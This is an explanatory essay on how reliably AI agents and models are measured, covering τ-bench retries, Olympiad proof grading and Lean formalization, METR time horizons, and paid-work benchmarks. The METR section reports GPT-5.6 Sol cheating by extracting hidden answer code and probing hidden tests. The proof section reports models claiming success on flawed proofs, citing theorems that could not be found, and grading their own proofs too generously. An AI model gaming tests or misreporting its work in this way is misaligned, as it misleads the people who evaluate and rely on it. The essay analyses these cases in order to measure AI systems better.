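Removing nearly half the tasks makes the measured success rate less precise. With 26 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is almost 10 percentage points, even for an agent that gives the same result on every run, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

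### Which errors a second attempt can fix

Pass^k can seem too harsh a measure for this work, because customers don't request the same refund eight times, and a company can let the agent try again or pass the case to a person. A reviewer on PREreview calls retries, fallback procedures and human checkpoints the main tools for making agents more reliable. The Princeton study tested only one setup per benchmark, so it didn't compare these tools.

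The objection is right that the number of customers who get a bad result depends on the per-trial success rate, not on pass^k. An agent that fails 20% of the time gives about 200 in every 1,000 customers a bad result, whether or not its failures cluster. But pass^k helps a company decide which kinds of request it can leave to the agent.

A retry can help only if somebody notices the error and can still undo it. A search that times out changes nothing, so the agent can repeat it. If the agent refunds the wrong amount, someone has to notice the mistake first, and correcting it takes more work than repeating a search.

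Some errors make the correct outcome impossible. In one of the τ-bench failures, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The agent exchanged one straight away and then could not exchange the other, because the policy allows only one exchange per order. Yao and colleagues excluded methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

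Other errors cause harm when the customer acts on them. Air Canada's chatbot told a man that he could claim a discount after travelling to a family funeral. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him damages. The chatbot might have given the right answer if he had asked again, but he had no reason to.

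The main difficulty with relying on retries is telling whether an attempt succeeded. τ-bench checks the final database against the correct result, but a company has no such reference for a live conversation. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute on this kind of task.

τ-bench gives the agent a tool for handing a case to a person, which is safer than risking a wrong change. But a needless handover leaves the customer's request undone, so the benchmark counts it as a failure, just like a refund to the wrong card, even though a company would much prefer the handover. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, hands over 15% of cases needlessly and makes a wrong change in the other 5%. Its pass^8 is only 17%, but it has a 66% chance of handling eight cases without a wrong change. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately would answer most of the objection.

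The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. At 99.9%, an airline with 10,000 requests a day would mishandle about ten of them. That may be acceptable for seat changes, but not when a customer loses something they can't get back. Agents can also be less reliable if a person reviews each action before it takes effect, which is one reason coding assistants spread despite their mistakes.

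Companies can also prevent some errors by building rules into the software. The tools in τ-bench reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they accept whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. For their practice tasks, Zeng and colleagues turned the written policy into database rules, so the database rejects any change that breaks them. An agent that attempts a forbidden refund gets an error message and can try something else. Such a rule would stop a second exchange on the same order, but it couldn't warn the agent, before the first exchange, that the customer had another item to send back.

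## Mathematical proofs: right answers, graded arguments and machine-checked proofs

A database rule can block a forbidden refund no matter how the agent reasoned. Mathematicians have a much more general tool, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and rejects any with a gap. Most tests of mathematical skill use simpler checks, either comparing a final number with the right one or having experts grade the whole argument.

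### One problem, two checkers

The AIME, an American school contest, is a popular test for models because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark it by comparing two numbers, and a blind guess is right only once in a thousand. But an answer reached through bad reasoning is still marked correct if the number is right.

Strong AIME contestants go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. One of its 2025 problems was to find, with proof, every positive integer k for which

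$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}$$

comes out as a whole number whatever positive integer n is. When n = 2, the expression equals (2 + 2^k)/3, which is an integer only if k is even, so every odd k fails. A few more values of n suggest that every even k works, and this turns out to be true. A checker that compares answers would give full marks for "all even k" at this point. A grader would give very few, because most of the difficulty is in proving it for every n.

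Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem to eleven models, four times each. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases rewards on a single boxed answer, which leads models to look for one even when the problem calls for a proof.

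### How experts graded the 2025 Olympiad

Petrov and colleagues tested the models on all six USAMO problems. The four judges had all been on a national Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently graded each solution out of 7 points, giving partial credit according to a scheme written in advance. On the first problem, about the digits of a large number, a solution earned one point for a formula that gives each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

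They also had language models grade the same solutions, with the grading scheme and a correct solution to work from. The table shows seven of the eleven models, with average scores out of 42:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
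| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The best model got 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven models got less than 5%. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven wrote received full marks. Of the top four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three could have seen solutions in training.

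Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored close to the maximum on the AIME at the time, but only 25% and 19% on the USAMO. Part of that gap is due to the USAMO's harder problems, so it doesn't measure the effect of the stricter checker alone.

The judges recorded the first error in each failed solution. The most common error was a step that didn't follow, often one the model had called trivial. Other solutions relied on an unproven assumption or started from the wrong strategy. Models also checked a pattern in small cases and declared it true in general. This is enough to find the answer to the problem about even k, but not to prove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges couldn't find, including in all four attempts at the last problem.

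Students who fail an Olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Retrying would have helped little, because models often used the same wrong strategy every time. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on the first problem in all four attempts and no points on three of the others.

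The language models were poor substitutes for the expert judges. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did, and it ranked QwQ first. o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts' overall, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8.

### From 30% to gold medals

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 out of 42. It worked within the students' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, and nobody had confirmed the score independently when OpenAI announced it.

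*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement that a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard that month. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs, and it too received 35 points, or 83% of the marks, compared with 30% for the best model in *Proof or Bluff*. The contests and graders were different, but neither difference easily explains a gap this large.

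OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. The researchers described this to Scientific American as a step towards fixing the tendency of models to make things up. A missing answer scores zero, just as a wrong one does, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

By February 2026, experts were grading proofs of research problems. Eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own work, whose solutions they had never published, in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

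OpenAI entered a model still in training. OpenAI has given both five and six as the number of proofs likely to be correct, and mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts, so the score partly reflects selection by experts, which a user without their knowledge couldn't repeat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

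### What Lean guarantees

Expert grading is slow, and experts disagree and miss things. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. Lean takes a theorem written as a formal statement and a proof written as code, and checks that every step follows from Lean's rules, the stated assumptions and results already proved. An evaluator must also confirm that the code doesn't use the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing step, or add new axioms. If the proof passes these checks, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in Lean.

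Lean rejects a proof for a small slip, even when a human grader would give it six points out of seven. A more serious limitation is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement is what the author meant to prove.

Subtraction is a good example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is no −2 among them, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and a programmer writes:

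```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof on the last line, which uses only the fact that no natural number is less than zero. The theorem holds even when someone withdraws £5 from a balance of £3, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. If the programmer changes ℕ to ℤ, the symbol for all the integers, the statement becomes false, because 3 − 5 is then −2. The original theorem is true and its proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether a withdrawal would overdraw the account.

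The same convention can make a true claim false. Subtracting a number and adding it back should change nothing, but with Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Contradictory assumptions are another problem. If a statement begins "for every n greater than 5 and less than 3", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists.

### How often the formal statement is wrong

Specialists make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and checked the findings themselves:

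| Result of the audit | Theorems |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written | 7 |
| The Lean statement was wrong | 11 |

After human review, 22% of the statements were wrong. The researchers fixed them before release, and nobody has reported another error since. The seven errors in the published papers were mostly trivial omissions that any expert would fill in without noticing. Such omissions make translation hard, because a translator who copies the text exactly can end up with a false statement.

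According to the same paper, FormalConjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026. Its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't have the intended meaning. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several and others may have undiscovered errors.

### A valid formal proof beside a different written one

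Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, the written proof it came from may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to put this argument into Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, so the check didn't reveal the error in the written proof.

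They found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that one can, along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. In one place, the paper claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control another quantity, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. In another, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

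Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to review the paper in the usual way before they rely on its intermediate results.

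Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released its largest collection of results, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Two of the most prominent results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, were among the exceptions.

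Fewer than half of the main results have Lean proofs. At the time of the release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, had Lean code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited the repository's own figure of about 42% of the main results. Coverage differs by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts close to his specialism, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof.

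OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could have errors. The first error came to light within a day. A sign error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

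Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

The results have less outside confirmation than some coverage suggested. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the advisory group of mathematicians says that its involvement does not validate them, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the group as independent and said it had confirmed them. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searches 38 of the families for new mathematical ideas but doesn't certify the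 proofs either.

Reviewers also have trouble reading the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and getting an answer that described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". Language models graded the Olympiad proofs badly, so this answer is weak evidence for or against the result.

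A Lean proof can be just as hard to follow. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured the code in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. 40% of the proofs were longer than they would have been without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean accepts such proofs because an unnecessary step can still be valid.

The release also shows only the successes. Dividing its 372 families by the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed gives 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate, because a single family can contain several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this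 selective reporting by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

OpenAI's announcement of 26 October gave reviewers even less material on one of its three results. The company says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Outsiders can't yet check the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI is withholding it until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it's correct.

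### Many attempts with a strict or a weak checker

Sound proofs can come from an unreliable model if the checker is strict enough. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, propose Lean proofs as a remedy for this unreliability and test the method on open problems. Because Lean rejects every failed proof, a model can fail thousands of times while wasting only computation. Pass@k is the right measure in this setting.

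With a weak checker, the same search can find incorrect proofs that the checker accepts. If a conjecture is false, it has no correct proof, so any proof a reviewer accepts is wrong. More attempts make it more likely that the reviewer will accept one, while with Lean the chance stays at zero.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much, because they can miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro drafted it, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed the draft. A specialised checking tool called OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without finding a problem, but OSVerify found another error, which again broke the argument. The notes also report that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake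 in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses an error or flags a sound step.

When Lean checks a proof, the remaining risk is that the statement is wrong, and in a search across many problems, wrong statements can make up a larger share of the solved problems than of those attempted. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 open problems in Lean, and 100 of the statements are wrong. In 20 of those, the mistake makes the problem trivial, as it did for the bank. If the model solves all 20, none of the other 80 and 2% of the 900 sound problems, it will report 38 solutions. Lean will have accepted all 38, but 20 of them won't solve the intended problem.

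The company can avoid this by having experts read the statement of each solved problem, and the definitions it uses, before announcing anything. That is far less work than refereeing the proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026 with Lean proofs of its ten results, ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On Lean's public leaderboard, too, people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and a program verifies the solutions.

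## Long tasks at 50% and at 80% reliability

A failed attempt is a small loss in a search for Lean proofs, but a much larger one when an agent works for hours on a piece of software. Anyone who wants to hand over long tasks therefore needs to know how the success rate changes with task length.

METR measures this with the "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than the human.

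### From timed humans to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable time for a task, experts usually estimate one.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
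3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted success rate is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

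On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who can accept failure half the time could give it tasks about ten times as long as someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% and "at least 16 hours" for 50%, giving only a minimum because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

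### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

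Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one step meant failing the task. Ten requirements met 95% of the time each combine into a strict score of 60% in the same way. The pattern would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

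The model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon is enough to predict every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon about 0.015 times as long. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they had since 2019, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord's evidence was that his curves fitted METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curves, judged by eye. He also compared the two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, and found a ratio of 0.25, which he thought was close enough given the noise. Later models fit less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5:

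| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |

Every ratio is below 0.32, and Opus 4.5 misses the prediction by more than a factor of three. Its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The two formulas give very different success rates for it:

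| Human time | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 24% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 6% |

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. Its parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than Ord's original model predicted, and better on long ones. Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026.

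A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is much closer to 27 minutes but still too high, and Ord says he is puzzled by the remaining gap.

Humans have an even lower k, about 0.37. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours. The correct figure strengthens his case that humans don't have a constant failure rate.) This may be because people are better at correcting early mistakes, but mixing people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

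### Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard

Mixing can also explain the agents' curves, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose his model holds exactly for every task, but the agent's half-life is 100 hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and 15 minutes on the rest. Over the whole set, the success rate falls to 80% at 11 minutes and to 50% at 97 minutes. The ratio is 0.11, about the same as for Opus 4.5, even though the failure rate never changes during any task. METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't record when a failed attempt went wrong, so it can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

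In METR's tests, GPT-5's reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its pass^8 (the chance that eight attempts at a task all succeed) would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it succeeded half the time on every task.

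The 80% in an 80% horizon is an average over many different jobs, so it differs from a success rate over repeated runs of one customer's request. A company that gives Opus 4.5 the same 27-minute job every day may find that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

Part of the gap between the two horizons comes from how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon (METR, 2026). In that March 2026 analysis, which used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main example, a METR statistician changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved.

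The analysis also fitted all models with the same steepness. This predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's usual method, so the apparent differences in steepness between models may be largely noise. With a shared steepness, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 8.4 hours at 50% reliability and 1.6 hours at 80%, a ratio of 0.19. The usual method gives a ratio of roughly 0.10. Ord's 0.32 still looks too high, but the factor of three for Opus 4.5 probably exaggerates the problem.

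Errors in the human times tend to make the 80% horizon look too short. The statistician estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

### Three runs at four lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, set out to measure how repeated success changes with length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks in each field at each of four lengths. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the standard setup, the per-trial success rates were:

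| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks but only fourth on the longest, so a buyer who tests only short tasks can choose the wrong model for long ones. Average partial scores fell much more in software engineering, from 0.90 to 0.44, than in document processing, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent.

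Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" using pass^k, but their main tables report only per-trial success rates and partial scores. DeepSeek V3's pass^3 on the longest tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 80%, depending on how its failures cluster.

They conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but this conclusion depends on how they measure task length. For Qwen3 30B, they treat the 30–120 minute tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones, although people take at least six times as long to do them. The longest tasks take people at least 24 times as long as the shortest. At a constant failure rate per minute, DeepSeek V3 would succeed on at most 17% of these longest tasks, but it succeeded on 80%. When length is measured in human time, as Ord and METR measure it, these results agree with Hamilton's finding that long tasks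 are easier than a constant rate implies.

They also found that stronger models' results vary more on long tasks than on short ones, which they call a sign of capability. Most of this follows from the success rates, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is largest at 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's success rate fell from 90.7% on the two shorter groups to 72.7% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.35, and the measured factor was 2.37.

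Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. Splitting alone may not help, because every piece has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks and 79.8% of the longest ones. If the outcomes were independent, it would complete all of a set of four short tasks about 74% of the time, which is less than its success rate on the longest tasks. Splitting is more useful if somebody can check each piece and repeat the ones that fail.

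### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

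The horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's best published horizon rose about fivefold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR changed its set of tasks in between. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. It would have looked like an enormous advance under the most generous rule.

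Someone who wants working software should prefer to count these attempts as failures, because a program that copies the expected answer doesn't meet the specification. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as successes treats a checker's false accepts as correct work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats.

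### The case for the 50% figure

The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate. A few broken tasks hardly move the point where half the attempts succeed, but they can ruin an estimate that depends on rare failures. In a January 2026 note, a METR researcher writes that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve, which is defined by two numbers (METR, 2026). An improvement on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

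The note also argues that the trend matters more than any single model's score. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which makes it a poor guide to what to delegate. But horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error barely affects the estimated growth rate. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so the choice of threshold hardly changed the trend.

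This is a good defence of the 50% figure as a measure of progress, but it became weaker in 2026, when the best models reached the upper end of the test's range. METR had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and most of the longer ones had estimated completion times rather than times measured from human attempts. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours at least falls where METR had plenty of shorter and longer tasks to compare.

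METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these November evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Performance on some tasks kept improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

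In OpenAI's records of its own research work, agents also succeeded less often than METR's horizons might suggest. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates differed more by type of task than between these two lengths. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

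In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. The gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's horizon is hard to dismiss, and METR itself has warned that its tasks are tidier than real work. The slow growth is weaker evidence, because staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and OpenAI warns that its mix of tasks may have changed.

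### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR's January note says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The existing tests can't measure a time horizon at that level. A METR researcher estimates that measuring one at 99% would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has for all lengths combined.

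Those tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The audits of SWE-bench found faults in far more than 2% of its tasks.

Without enough data, estimates of the 99% horizon depend on the formula used. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate gives about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. Replacing the constant rate with a better model, the Weibull curve, doesn't resolve the disagreement. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

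## Paid work: preferred by an expert or accepted by a client

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, where an attempt either passes or fails. Much paid computer work produces a report, a floor plan or a video, and somebody has to judge whether it's good enough. Two benchmarks from late 2025 tested AI models on work like this. The best model on one equalled or beat a human professional in almost half the comparisons, while the best agent on the other completed one project in forty.

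### Two ways to grade a deliverable

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or photos, and a deliverable made by a human. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and model deliverables without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

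The other benchmark comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 finished projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

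| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Graders | Three experts per deliverable | Three evaluators, majority vote |
| Time to grade | Over an hour per comparison | 11 minutes on average |
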